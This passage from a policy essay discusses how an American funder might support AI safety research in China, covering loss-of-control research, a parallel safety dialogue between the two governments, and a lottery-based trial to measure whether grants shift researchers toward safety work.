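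A funder could also choose work that China seems least likely to pay for. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in Chinese and other frontier models, but protection against loss of human control was not. A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. A grant for research on loss of control would therefore be less likely to fund work that would have happened anyway.

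Publishing the results would also help this program, though it would defeat a payment meant to keep know-how secret. If a Chinese researcher finds a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its operators, an American funder should want every developer to use it, including Chinese ones. This argument is strongest for research that prevents accidents that could harm people everywhere. It is weaker for a technique that mainly makes a product more dependable, or that reveals how to get around another country's safeguards.

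### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan proposes an alternative without payments, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, and the two would share warnings about new threats and some methods for testing models. Officials would meet through the government dialogue that the two presidents agreed to establish in May 2026, while outside experts could discuss less sensitive subjects. The agreement followed a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

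The talks would not depend on trust. If Chinese officials said they test for a certain danger, the Americans would not have to believe them, but detailed questions would often show whether the officials had thought seriously about it. Sheehan also wants to keep chips out of the discussion, because he thinks a country that improves safety only in return for looser export controls would do it halfheartedly.

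A laboratory that runs safety tests because a foreign grant pays for them may stop when the grant ends, while one that fears an accident has a reason to continue. Parallel safety work also avoids most of the legal problems and creates no job vacancies.

The weakness of this approach is that each government funds only what it already considers important, and the think tank's ranking suggests that Beijing may neglect loss of control. Sheehan himself says the approach might not be enough. Small grants for neglected topics could supplement it without becoming a bargaining tool, if both governments allowed them.

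### What a fair trial would measure

A trial could provide the fair comparison group missing from the evidence on the post-Soviet grants. The funder would identify all the applicants good enough to support, then pick the winners from among them by lottery. The Alignment Project received 800 applications for 60 awards, which suggests there could be enough good candidates.

The funder would mainly compare the shares of winners and losers who work mostly on safety three years later. If 60 percent of winners and 40 percent of losers did, the funder would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $100,000 per winner, the grants would cost $9.5 million a year. Twenty-eight research groups might not supply enough applicants, so the trial would have to attract students and people from outside the field, who are also the most likely to change direction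 because of a grant.

To measure replacement, researchers would follow the teams that the winners left. They would record whether each team hired someone, how long that took and how experienced the new hire was. Employers might not cooperate, but researchers could get a rough answer from job advertisements and the author lists of papers.

The funder would also need to test the methods that came out of the grants. An outside laboratory could train the same model with and without each method, then compare the two versions' dangerous failures and general ability. This would measure Sheehan's ratio. A method's value would also depend on whether any Chinese developer adopted it.

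Recipients should be able to report privately whether the grant had led to police questioning or a loss of state funding. The study would also have to continue after the money stopped. Otherwise, it would count a student as a success even if they spent three years on safety and then joined ByteDance to train larger models.
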